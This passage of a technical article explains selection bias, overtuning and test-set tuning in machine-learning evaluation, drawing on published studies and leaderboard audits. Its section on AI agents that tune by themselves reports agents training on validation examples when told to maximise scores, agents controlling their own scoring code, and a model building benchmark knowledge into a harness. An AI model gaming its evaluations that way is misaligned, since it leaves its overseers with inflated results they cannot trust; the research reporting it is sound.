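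Some published gains disappeared in these repeated tests. The Open-RS family of models had published gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests, but the retest showed no statistically significant improvement. Of the models trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter original, only DeepScaleR had clear gains across the benchmarks.

In the same tests, changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes the least probable tokens, moved them by up to 8. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed the AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten seeds on small tests and tuning the temperature and top-p separately for each model. The tuning should use questions that aren't on the test, because picking the best of eleven temperatures by their test scores would add selection bias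 to the result, even after averaging over seeds.

### Fresh data and nested cross-validation

The simplest remedy is to score the winning configuration on a separate test set, where its score has a new sampling error that averages zero. Suppose 30 configurations all have a true accuracy of 94%, and a researcher compares them on 5,000 validation images. The best validation score could be expected to reach 94.7%, but the winner would average 94.0% on the test set. The researcher can try any number of configurations on the validation set without biasing the test result.

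This works well when there are plenty of data. Varma and Simon studied a case with few data, the classification of tissue samples by the activity of thousands of genes. They generated at least 1,000 artificial datasets, each with 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 random measurements per sample. The classes didn't differ, so no classifier could have a true error rate below 50%. They then tuned two standard classifiers by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error found, which averaged 37.8% for one and 41.7% for the other. On more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

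Cross-validation had kept every sample out of the training of the model that classified it. The bias arose because all 40 samples had helped to choose the settings. Nested cross-validation, another name for the double cross-validation that Bengio mentions, prevents this. For the first classifier, Varma and Simon's procedure was:

1. Set aside one of the 40 samples.
2. Tune the classifier on the other 39, using ordinary ten-fold cross-validation to pick the best setting.
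3. Train a classifier on all 39 with that setting, and use it to classify the sample set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the 40 samples and report the share of errors.

The estimated error was 54.2%, much closer to the true 50%. On other datasets, where ten of the genes did differ between the classes, nested cross-validation of the second classifier gave 35.3% when the true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute these slight overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the 54.2%, since an extra sample doesn't help when the classes don't differ. A likelier cause is that setting aside one sample leaves 19 of its class and 20 of the other, which biases the prediction towards the wrong class.

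The statistician Mervyn Stone had defined the same procedure decades earlier, according to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, which credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the bias can be in practice.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, traced the problem to the variance of the score used for tuning. Researchers often choose a score because it is unbiased, but if it varies a lot, a search can still pick settings that scored well by chance. Cawley and Talbot found that the effects were often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. They concluded that tuning is part of the training procedure and that researchers must redo it for every new sample of data. Because each round may choose different settings, the resulting estimate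 describes the whole procedure.

Nested cross-validation usually costs too much for deep networks. With 30 configurations, five outer rounds and five-fold cross-validation inside each, it takes 750 tuning runs and five final runs. Each run trains on part of the data, so the total compute is about that of 484 full runs. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, that would cost about $57 million, compared with $3.5 million for 30 ordinary trials. Jordan's CIFAR-10 program could complete the same procedure in under half an hour.

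Nesting is also less necessary with large datasets. Its main advantage is that every example can be used for both training and testing, which matters with 40 samples but much less with 50,000. Deep-learning researchers therefore normally use one fixed test set.

### Contamination is a different problem

A test score can also be too high because of contamination, where test examples, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Because the model was trained on some of the answers, its score can be inflated even if it is the only model anyone trained. Selection bias comes from choosing between scores, and can occur without any test examples in the training data. The blog post *paper thoughts* reports that Hosseini and colleagues introduced the term "over-hyping" in 2020 for tuning on the test set, to distinguish the two problems.

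A larger test set reduces selection bias but may do nothing about contamination. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%, and it has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test questions. It gets those right and half of the rest, for a score of 55%. If the memorised share stays at a tenth, the score is 5 points too high whether the test has 30 questions or 10,000. If the models are equally good, selection bias halves each time the number of questions quadruples.

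Keeping the test questions private helps prevent contamination, but as Xu and colleagues point out, the winner's curse persists because it comes from sampling noise. Testing on new questions can expose both problems, but it doesn't show which one occurred. In the retests of mathematics models, two of the models trained from DeepSeek's original improved on AIME 2024, but their gains did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. Their developers may have selected models that happened to suit the 2024 questions, or similar questions may have been in the training data.

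## When more tuning picks a worse model

Even if the winning validation score is too high, the winner may still be the best configuration tried. A search does more harm when it rejects a configuration for one that scores higher on the validation set but does worse on fresh data. Keeping the test set untouched doesn't prevent this, because the researcher uses it only after the search has discarded the better model. The test then gives an unbiased estimate of the worse model's accuracy.

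### Overtuning, meta-overfitting and test regret

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave this kind of harm a formal definition. They work with error instead of accuracy, so lower is better. Let $\lambda_t$ be the configuration tried in trial $t$, and $\lambda^*_t$ the one with the lowest validation error in the first $t$ trials, which is the search's current choice. Write $\text{val}(\lambda)$ for a configuration's validation error and $\text{test}(\lambda)$ for its true error. Then

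$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{s \le t} \text{test}(\lambda^*_s)$$

$$\text{meta-overfitting}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \text{val}(\lambda^*_t)$$

$$\text{test regret}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{s \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_s)$$

Overtuning compares the current choice with the search's earlier choices, while test regret compares it with every configuration tried, including those that never had the best validation score. Meta-overfitting is the gap between the current choice's validation and test errors, and selection bias is the average size of that gap.

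Suppose a search runs four trials:

| Trial | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 9.8% | 12.0% |

The validation error falls with every trial, so each configuration replaces the one before it. The true error falls once and then rises. The search ends on the fourth configuration, with overtuning of 12.0 − 11.0 = 1.0 points and meta-overfitting of 12.0 − 9.8 = 2.2 points. Test regret is also 1.0, because every configuration was the current choice at some point. If a fifth trial had a validation error of 10.0% and a true error of 10.5%, the search would not select it, so overtuning would stay at 1.0, but test regret would rise to 1.5.

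A gap that is the same for every configuration is harmless because it doesn't change their ranking. Overtuning can happen only if the gap grows from one choice to a later one, as it does here, from 0.4 points in the second trial to 2.2 in the fourth.

To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement in true error that the search achieved over its first configuration. Here the ratio is 1.0 / (12.5 − 11.0), or 0.67, so the search lost two thirds of what it had gained. A ratio above 1 means the final choice is worse than the first configuration, which they call severe overtuning.

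Overtuning compares the final choice with the best earlier one in hindsight, so it can't be negative, and even a sensible search will show some. If all the scores are equally noisy, as in the simple model behind the selection-bias formula, the configuration with the best validation score also has the best expected accuracy. Extra random trials then improve the winner on average, and overtuning is bad luck in a particular search. But if some configurations have much noisier scores than others, more trials can make the average result worse, because the noisy ones win too often.

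### How often it happens

Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in seven published collections of tuning runs, all based on random search or a fixed grid. In about 38.5% of the runs, tuning never reduced the true error by more than 0.001 from that of the first configuration, or 0.1 percentage points for accuracy. They excluded these runs because dividing by an improvement close to zero gives meaningless ratios. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and about 70% lost less than a tenth of their improvement. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first or default configuration.

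Ten percent of the remaining runs is about 6% of all runs. The overall share that ended worse than they started could be well above that, because the excluded runs include those where the first configuration was the best one the search chose. However, a loss can be tiny and still count as severe, as when a search gains 0.2 points and then loses 0.3. Some of the measured overtuning also comes from noise in the test scores, which Schneider and colleagues had to use in place of true errors. When a search swaps one configuration for another that is equally good, the new one will look worse on the test set about half the time.

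Overtuning was much more common in some collections than in others. In two of them, it occurred in more than half of the runs and was severe in more than 15%. One, TabRepo, covers 175 tabular datasets. The other comes from a 2024 study by Nagler and colleagues and uses ten classification tasks with at most 5,000 examples for training and validation.

The three large deep-learning collections showed very little overtuning, although their searches were the longest. Overtuning was almost absent in FCNet, which has 62,208 configurations of a small network for each of four datasets. LCBench has 2,000 configurations for each of 35 datasets, and PD1 has at least 1,300 for each of 18 tasks, many with larger networks. A long search is therefore not dangerous in itself, and the size of the noise relative to the real differences between configurations matters more.

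Deep networks can also be overtuned. In several of the collections with smaller datasets, neural networks were more prone to overtuning than most tree-based methods. The evidence on large networks comes mainly from PD1, and Schneider and colleagues left out several of its language tasks and its ImageNet runs with one standard network because of failed or incomplete data. None of the collections includes language models as large as those developers now train.

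### Data size, metric and length of search

Nagler and colleagues had systematically varied the conditions of their searches, so Schneider and colleagues could estimate the effect of each condition by analysing 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each. With 5,000 examples instead of 500, the odds of any overtuning were about 47% lower, and when it occurred, its relative size was about a third smaller. The type of model had a larger effect, with odds five times higher for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, than for a simple linear model.

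Log loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability, led to overtuning slightly more often than accuracy did, but the overtuning was less than half as large. This is probably because accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the decision threshold. On a small validation set, many configurations then tie, so the search replaces its best configuration less often, but a few lucky examples can decide the winner. Log loss changes with every small shift in the probabilities, so the search switches more often between nearly equal configurations.

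Longer searches had more overtuning, but the fitted curve gives nearly the same odds of it after 250 trials as after 500. By then a new configuration rarely replaces the current best, so there are few further chances to switch to a worse one.

### Does Bayesian optimisation make it worse?

Because Bayesian optimisation learns from earlier scores, it may concentrate on configurations that happen to suit the validation set. Schröder (2024), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared the two search methods on 64 datasets, most with 500 validation examples or fewer. He ran each search 100 times, with 250 trials per run to choose a complete procedure, including the data preparation and learning algorithm.

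On 46 of the 48 classification datasets, the model selected with Bayesian optimisation had a larger gap between validation and test accuracy than the one selected with random search. On an income-prediction dataset, the gap was 2.2 points with Bayesian optimisation and 1.4 with random search. Yet Bayesian optimisation usually led to slightly better test accuracy. Rounded to a tenth of a point, its test accuracy was higher on 37 datasets, tied on nine and lower on two.

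Schröder also tested whether the gap grew during the search, which would be a sign of adaptive overfitting. He reports a significant trend on 41 of the 48 classification tasks but only three of the 16 regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, and concludes that most regression tasks resist adaptive overfitting. This contrast depends on a mistake in how he corrected for running many tests. The usual correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, but his thresholds for the classification tasks equal 0.05 raised to the power of that number, and his threshold for regression is just as extreme. Applying the usual correction to his p-values gives a significant upward trend on 47 classification tasks and 14 regression tasks. The trend was still much weaker in regression, with a typical correlation of about 0.04 between the trial number and the gap, compared with 0.18 in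 two-class problems.

Schneider and colleagues studied two Bayesian optimisation programs on Nagler's datasets. The odds of overtuning were 9% higher than with random search for one program and 21% higher for the other, but the relative size of the overtuning was about a quarter smaller for both. They also found slightly more meta-overfitting, although for one program the increase could have been due to chance.

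These results are compatible with Schröder's because meta-overfitting and overtuning measure different things. Suppose random search chooses a configuration with a validation error of 10.0% and a true error of 11.4%, after dropping one with a true error of 11.0%. Meta-overfitting is 1.4 points and overtuning is 0.4 points. Bayesian optimisation might choose a configuration with a validation error of 9.2% and a true error of 11.0%, after dropping one with a true error of 10.9%. It then has more meta-overfitting (1.8 points) but less overtuning (0.1 points), and its final model is better.

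Bayesian optimisation could produce this pattern by concentrating on a good region. It then compares many similar configurations, so it often swaps one for another that is only slightly worse. It also has more chances to find a configuration that scores well by luck. Part of the drop in relative overtuning may be arithmetic, though, because relative overtuning divides the loss by the search's improvement over its first configuration, so a larger improvement gives a lower value for the same loss. Schröder's test accuracies are therefore better evidence that Bayesian optimisation is worth using despite its larger gap.

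### Remedies

Repeated cross-validation has the most consistent support. In the analysis by Schneider and colleagues, five rounds of five-fold cross-validation lowered the odds of overtuning by 38% compared with a single validation set, and reduced the relative size of overtuning by about as much. A single round lowered the odds by 25%. Both methods also reduced test regret. But five rounds require training every configuration 25 times, each time on 80% of the data. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, this would raise the cost of one trial from $117,000 to about $2.3 million.

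Cross-validation doesn't remove the problem either. Schröder estimates that Bayesian optimisation with ten-fold cross-validation still leaves a gap of 1.0 to 1.5 points on two-class tasks of similar size. Where data are plentiful, using a larger validation set takes much less compute than cross-validation because it requires no extra training. When Schröder increased the validation set from 100 to 10,000 examples on four datasets, with the amount of training data fixed, the searches chose better models. The gap also shrank, but the part added by Bayesian optimisation shrank more slowly than the rest.

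Reshuffling means drawing a new random split into training and validation data for every trial. Nagler and colleagues found that it can lead to better final models than a fixed split, especially with a single validation set and ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. In that setting, Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling lowered the odds of overtuning by 23% and reduced test regret. Across all settings, however, it made overtuning slightly more common and had no clear effect on test regret.

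In the setting where reshuffling helped, it also increased meta-overfitting by about 0.055 on a metric that runs from 0 to 1. This makes sense because configurations scored on different examples share fewer of their errors. Reshuffling probably helps by preventing a group of similar configurations from winning repeatedly just because it suits one split. It is therefore useful for choosing a configuration, but it makes the winning validation score even less suitable for reporting.

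The evidence for stopping the search early is weaker. Makarova and colleagues proposed a rule in 2022 that ends Bayesian optimisation once the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the noise in the best configuration's score. Schneider and colleagues found that this lowered the odds of overtuning by about 42%. But a search that stops after one trial has no overtuning, so short searches look better on this measure. The final models were worse on the test set nearly as often as they were better, and most of the differences were small. The rule is reasonable for saving computation, but it doesn't reliably produce a better model.

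Another option is to choose the final configuration by its score on a separate selection set that the search never uses. In a 2018 study of 118 datasets, Lévesque found that this made the final models worse because it left less data for the search. Lévesque got better results by choosing the configuration with the best score predicted by the Bayesian model, which smooths out some of the noise.

Schröder tried hiding information from the search. He modified Bayesian optimisation so that it received a configuration's training score when that was close to the validation score, and otherwise the validation score with added noise. Averaged over the classification tasks, this reduced the gap by 12% but also lowered the chosen model's test accuracy by 0.3%.

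### AI agents that tune by themselves

Besides proposing trials, language models can now work as agents that edit the training code and run the whole search themselves. An agent can change far more than a fixed list of hyperparameters, so it might seem especially likely to overfit the validation set.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with Claude agents on eight datasets, including ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a language-modelling task. The agents ran for up to several hundred rounds and saw only each model's validation score. The agents' gains held on a separate holdout set for all eight datasets. The validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples for every task scored by accuracy.

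The agents did just as well when their only feedback was whether a new model beat the best so far. This restriction also gives a mathematical guarantee. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so if an agent makes at most 50 submissions, the first seven improvements can occur in at most

$$\binom{49}{6} \approx 14 \text{ million}$$

different patterns. Given the training data and random seeds, the seventh improvement is therefore one of at most $N = 14$ million models. With $n$ validation examples, the difference between validation and true accuracy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

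$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all of these models at once. With 5,000 examples, and the 5% risk of error divided equally among the seven improvements, the limit is 4.7 points. Because $N$ appears inside a logarithm, even millions of possible models allow only limited overfitting. The actual gaps on the five classification datasets were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

Bertran and colleagues also made the agents overfit. They gave the agents the validation examples, told them to maximise validation performance at all costs, and on several tasks used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent reached a new best score, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. This was often due to contamination, because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

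In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) also found that gains carried over to the test set. They gave six kinds of agent 100 steps on each of 18 research tasks and kept the test set hidden. The best agent improved the test score by an average of 0.193, where 1 is the full range from the worst to the best possible score. A much simpler agent, which kept any change that improved the validation score, reached 0.192. But any result below the starting point counts as zero, so these averages can't show how often an agent made the model worse.

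Whether an agent benefits from more search time can depend on how its candidate models are scored. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. When the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, they beat 56.8% of the human entries after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. When a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden examples, the share rose from 71.8% to 76.0% over the same period. Using a separate selection set to choose the final model made little further difference.

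Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise and faulty scoring, rather than true overfitting, had limited the agents' performance. By Schneider's definition, though, replacing a good model with one that had a lucky split is overtuning. The result doesn't contradict the finding that reshuffling helps random search, because these agents also controlled the scoring code, and a bug could give a poor model a perfect score.

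With very little validation data, the gains from tuning can disappear completely on new data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used results from six AI models to try 34 methods of predicting a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on only 32 of them. The validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One extra model is a small test, but the agent had clearly fitted its method to the original six.

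An agent can also find a good solution and then replace it with a worse one. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which an agent based on the Kimi K3 model searched for a mathematical formula to fit some data. Within eight minutes it had one that explained 96% of the variation in the development data, which served as its validation set, and 59% in hidden data from outside the development data's range. Further optimisation then led it to select a formula that did worse on the hidden data. This is a single case, and predicting outside the original range is harder than predicting fresh data from the same source. Agents that start from a strong solution may face this risk more often because, according to *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), the differences between their candidates are then often no larger than the noise.

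*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studied automated searches for better harnesses, the programs that prepare a language model's prompts and handle its answers. Across 16 settings, choosing the harness on separate validation data improved test results in some cases but did not reliably prevent overfitting. Even a gain on held-out questions could be misleading. In one case, the stronger model that wrote the harness built knowledge of the benchmark into it, which raised scores on the search, validation and test questions.

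## Tuning on the test set and how much it inflates results

Test-tuning means choosing a configuration by its score on the same data that produces the reported result. Fleuret tells students to avoid it "at all costs". Researchers do it anyway, often because the official test labels are secret and the validation set is the only labelled data outside the training set. This inflates results by anywhere from about a tenth of a percentage point to several points, depending mainly on the size of the test set. If every method is tuned on the test set in the same way, the ranking mostly stays the same.

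### How a validation set becomes the test set

Benchmark organisers often withhold the test labels so that nobody can train or tune on them, and publish labels only for the training and validation sets. Many researchers choose their settings on the validation set and then report their score on that same set as their result.

ImageNet is the best-known case. Fregonara and colleagues document that researchers routinely use its 50,000 validation images as the test set. PyTorch's official ImageNet example scores the network on these images after every epoch and saves a separate copy of the best checkpoint. A default run lasts 90 epochs, so anyone who publishes the best score is reporting the highest of 90 scores. In the code for three well-known image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, the printed output labels the validation images as the test set.

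Choosing a checkpoint this way probably inflates ImageNet accuracy only slightly. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on 50,000 images is only 0.19 points, and neighbouring checkpoints share most of their errors. Setting aside 50,000 of the 1.28 million training images for validation would avoid the problem and use only 4% of them.

GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks whose test labels stay on a server that scores submissions. Fregonara and colleagues list two language models, Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, as examples of test-tuning on GLUE, but BERT is a poor example because its developers followed the recommended procedure. *BERT* (2018) reports that they chose among four learning rates on the validation set and, for the larger model on small datasets, kept the best of several random restarts. They then submitted each of the two model sizes to the server once to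 get their main GLUE results. Only secondary experiments, such as a comparison of model sizes, used validation scores as results.

For each task, *RoBERTa* (2019) tried six combinations of batch size and learning rate, used the validation score to decide when to stop training, and published validation scores. It reported the median of five seeds, which removes most of the luck of the seed but not the luck of the particular validation examples, which affects all five seeds. RoBERTa had the best published score on all nine validation sets but on only four of the nine tasks on the server. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, it led the rival model XLNet by 4.4 points on the validation set and tied with it on the server. Test-tuning is only one possible reason for these differences, because the server entries combined several models and some rivals also trained on several tasks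 at once.

Some researchers describe the practice openly. In *Token Dropping for Efficient BERT Pretraining* (2022), the team fine-tuned every model with the same four settings and reported each model's best validation result. Picking the best result makes the scores too high, but every model got the same number of tries. Fregonara and colleagues set out to determine whether such scores still allow a fair comparison.

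### The 36,000-model experiment

They used five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, three GLUE tasks, and MNIST-1D, a small artificial dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits. Besides CoLA, the GLUE tasks were RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same). They used eight networks for each benchmark. The GLUE networks were pretrained language models with 12 million to 142 million parameters, including small versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

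For each network, the researchers repeated the following procedure 30 times:

1. Draw a new random split into training, validation and test data, with validation and test sets of equal size.
2. Draw 30 random configurations, each with its own seed.
3. Train a model with each configuration and score it on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Pick the configuration with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compare their test scores.

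This makes 8 × 30 × 30 = 7,200 models per benchmark and 36,000 in all, which took about 8,000 GPU-hours. In the notation from the first section, the inflation in one run is

$$\Delta = A(\lambda^*_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}}) - A(\lambda^*_{\text{val}}, D_{\text{test}})$$

$\Delta$ can't be negative, because $\lambda^*_{\text{test}}$ has the highest test score of the 30 configurations. The validation and test sets come from the same pool and have the same size, so configurations chosen on either set do equally well on fresh data, on average. The average of $\Delta$ is therefore the selection bias in the test-tuned score.

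| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Inflation across the eight networks (points) | Average inflation | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.13 | 1.76 to 2.54 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.28 | 1.21 to 1.41 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.80 | 1.75 to 2.73 |

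Thirty equally good configurations with independent errors would give inflation of about 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on RTE, more than twice these figures. One reason for the gap is that the same configuration often scores best on both sets. The inflation was exactly zero in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs and 41% of the MNIST-1D runs, nearly always because both rules selected the same model. On MRPC, it was zero in only 13% of runs.

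The official validation set for RTE has 277 examples, about half as many as the test sets in this experiment. That makes the standard error about a third larger, so the same search there would probably inflate scores by at least a third more.

Tuning on the test set still inflates scores far less than training on it. When Fregonara and colleagues deliberately trained on the test set, every network scored 99% to 100%. Test-tuning closed at most 9.6% of the gap between the validation-tuned score and that result. Choosing one model out of 30 can reveal at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits of information about the test set, whereas training on it exposes the network to every label. In an analysis of which hyperparameters accounted for the inflation, the seed's share was only 16% to 28%, so test-tuning was not just selecting lucky seeds.

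The researchers also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newly collected photographs. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned models 86.12%, a difference within the noise. The test-tuned models' 0.12-point advantage on the original test set therefore reflected no real improvement, but tuning on the test set did not produce worse models either.

Choosing models by their CIFAR-10.1 scores raised the average on that set to 86.55%, a gain of about 0.4 points. This is roughly the inflation expected from a smaller and harder test, because the standard error of a score is about 3.4 times as large on CIFAR-10.1 as on the original test sets, and 3.4 × 0.12 is 0.41.

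### Comparing inflation with noise

In 35 of the 40 combinations of network and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of the validation-tuned scores. The exceptions were four networks on MRPC, and DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT) on RTE, where the inflation was 1.25 times the standard deviation. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the effect is comparable to ordinary experimental variation.

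That comparison understates the harm of test-tuning. Noise raises a score about as often as it lowers it, and averaging 30 runs makes it about 5.5 times smaller, whereas inflation always raises the score and isn't changed by averaging. The noise in this experiment also includes variation from drawing a new data split for every run. On a public benchmark everyone uses the same split, so that part of the noise largely cancels out when models are compared.

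### What happens to the ranking

When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all the networks on the test set and averaged over the 30 runs, the ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent networks swapped places in each ranking, so two of the 40 networks moved up a rank. The validation-tuned scores within those pairs differed by only 0.30 and 0.14 points, well within the noise. The top-ranked network stayed the same on each of the five benchmarks.

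By contrast, when only one network was test-tuned and its rivals kept their validation-tuned scores, 18 of the 40 networks would have overtaken at least one rival. On MNIST-1D, MRPC and RTE, a network could have taken first place this way. On RTE, for example, RoBERTa led DeBERTa by 73.62% to 73.08%, but test-tuning would have lifted DeBERTa to 74.65%.

A real benchmark has only one test set rather than 30, and single runs were less stable. On average, test-tuning all eight networks changed the order of 1.0 of the 28 pairs per run on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on MRPC. Two validation-tuned runs on different splits disagreed about more pairs, from 2.5 on CIFAR-10 to 7.2 on MRPC. For networks this close together, the choice of data split and seeds affects the ranking more than test-tuning does.

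### Is a test-tuned result worthless?

People who call a test-tuned result worthless assume that the tuning inflates the score, that the inflation is large enough to matter, that it differs between methods, and that readers can't detect it.

Tuning on the test set inflated scores on average in all 40 combinations. A search of three trials was enough to show the effect on four of the five benchmarks, while on CIFAR-10 it took about 15.

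However, part of the rise in score from tuning on the test set can be real if the test data differ from the validation data. In *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Suo, Wang and Li (2026) trained networks to recognise emotions from brain recordings of people watching film clips. They chose a checkpoint on one group of clips, scored it on another group, then swapped the groups. When the training, validation and test clips all came from the same recording session, choosing from 80 checkpoints instead of 5 raised the score on the clips used for selection by 6.2 points. The score on the other clips fell by 1.2 points, a change that could be due to chance.

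When the test clips came from a different session than the training clips, much more of the gain was real. On the three datasets, the same network gained 8.1, 8.0 and 9.1 points on the clips used for selection, and 4.5, 4.3 and 2.8 points on other clips from that session. Apparently some checkpoints suited the new session better, and selecting with labels from that session helped find them. Selecting on a separate validation session brought no clear gain, so someone using the network on a new session without labels would not get the improvement.

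Whether the inflation matters depends on the test and the claim. It can easily explain a one-point improvement on RTE, where it was 1.8 points, but not on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.12. The effect can be much larger when the score depends on a handful of examples. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited nine published programs for detecting intruders in records of a computer's activity. Four used the test labels to choose a checkpoint, a threshold or a set of models. For two of them, Orthrus and Velox, the auditors trained 40 models per dataset and saved seven checkpoints of each. Using the last checkpoint instead of the one with the best test score lowered the average detection score by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly halving it. In one of the two datasets, only 46 of about 357,000 scored items were labelled as part of an attack.

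Some of that drop may be real, since a model's best checkpoint can be better than its last. But when Moon and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by how well the other 39 models did at that point in training, the scores stayed within 0.04 of the last checkpoint's. So no stopping time was generally better, and the large gains came from picking a different checkpoint for each model.

The evidence that inflation differs between methods is mixed. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, inflation varied across networks, but not enough to change their ranking. On RTE, DistilBERT gained 2.81 points and RoBERTa 1.26, so a difference in inflation could entirely account for a claimed improvement of less than 1.5 points on that benchmark. Weaker networks tended to gain more on most of the benchmarks, which makes the gaps between networks look slightly smaller than they are.

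In the intrusion study, choosing checkpoints by test score had the opposite effect. Orthrus beat Velox on one dataset and lost to it on the other, whichever rule chose the checkpoints. But on the dataset where Orthrus won, choosing by test score nearly doubled its lead, from 0.10 to 0.19. Tuning on the test set can therefore greatly exaggerate a margin even when it doesn't change which system wins.

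Readers can detect tuning on the test set only if the researchers describe it or publish their code. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), a language model reviewing a paper on gesture recognition marked this flaw as critical. It was easy to find because the paper said that the weights with the highest test accuracy had been kept. The written description can also be wrong. The paper on MAGIC, one of the intrusion detectors, describes a threshold based on the false-alarm rate for harmless activity, but Moon and colleagues found that the released code sets it using the test labels. And if a team tried 200 configurations but described and published the code for only one, readers could not learn about the search from the paper or the code.

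When a paper discloses how it used the test set, readers can judge which way its results are biased. *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images* (2026) states that each single model's published result is the best test score among 24 checkpoints. The researchers selected their own method, which averages the weights of several checkpoints, using only validation data. Tuning on the test set therefore favoured the single models, so the paper probably understates any advantage of the new method.

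A test-tuned score on a small test set is a poor estimate of accuracy on fresh data, but a table in which every method had the same number of trials can still help show which method is better. Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to admit to test-tuning so that new work can be compared with older test-tuned results on equal terms, though they say they don't want to normalise the practice.

Under this proposal, careful researchers would feel pressure to tune on the test set too, since their scores would otherwise look worse. A better approach is to set aside part of the training data for validation and publish two test scores, one for the configuration that did best on the validation data and one for the configuration that did best on the test set. This takes no extra training runs because the trials already provide both scores. The first estimates accuracy on new data, and the second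 allows comparison with older papers.

### Thirty trials against 3,000

The finding that rankings survive comes from a narrow set of conditions. Fregonara and colleagues used only random search, because it was closest to the practice they found in published work. They point out that Bayesian optimisation, or a person adjusting settings after each result, could inflate results more. Their largest network had 142 million parameters, and they tested neither ImageNet nor any task where the model predicts a number. Most importantly, every network had the same budget of 30 trials.

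When the experiment was repeated with 100 trials for one MNIST-1D network, the inflation was still small compared with the noise. But the test set was also enlarged from 736 examples to 10,000, which reduces inflation, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the extra trials.

Suppose two teams tune equally good methods on the RTE test set, one with 30 random trials and the other with 3,000. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 30 is expected to be 2.04 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 3,000 to be 3.54 above it, about 1.7 times as far. If the average inflation of 1.8 points grows by the same factor, it reaches 3.1 points, giving the second team a 1.3-point lead from luck alone. That lead is larger than four of the seven gaps between neighbouring networks in the RTE ranking. On CIFAR-10, it would be only 0.09 points.

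These estimates assume that configuration quality is also normally distributed. If many configurations are about equally good and their errors are independent, the lead from luck could reach 3.1 points on RTE and 0.34 on CIFAR-10. The team with 3,000 trials would probably also find a truly better configuration. If both teams tuned on separate validation data, that advantage would remain but the lead from luck would disappear.

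A search of 3,000 trials is realistic for small language tasks. Any result in *BERT* takes at most an hour to reproduce from the pretrained model on a single Cloud TPU, Google's rented AI hardware. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports 625 fine-tuning runs of BERT on each of RTE, MRPC and CoLA, changing only the random seeds to study their effect. A team looking for a high score could run the same search.

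If two teams both tune on the test set but have unequal tuning budgets, inflation can differ between their methods by enough to change which one wins. Readers therefore need to know both that the teams tuned on the test set and how many configurations each team scored on it.

### The drug-property leaderboards

The Therapeutics Data Commons runs 22 public leaderboards for models that predict how a drug behaves in the body, including its absorption and toxicity. The test labels are public, so anyone can tune on them. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) examined the top three entries on every leaderboard, ten different models in all, and found that only three of the models passed every check.

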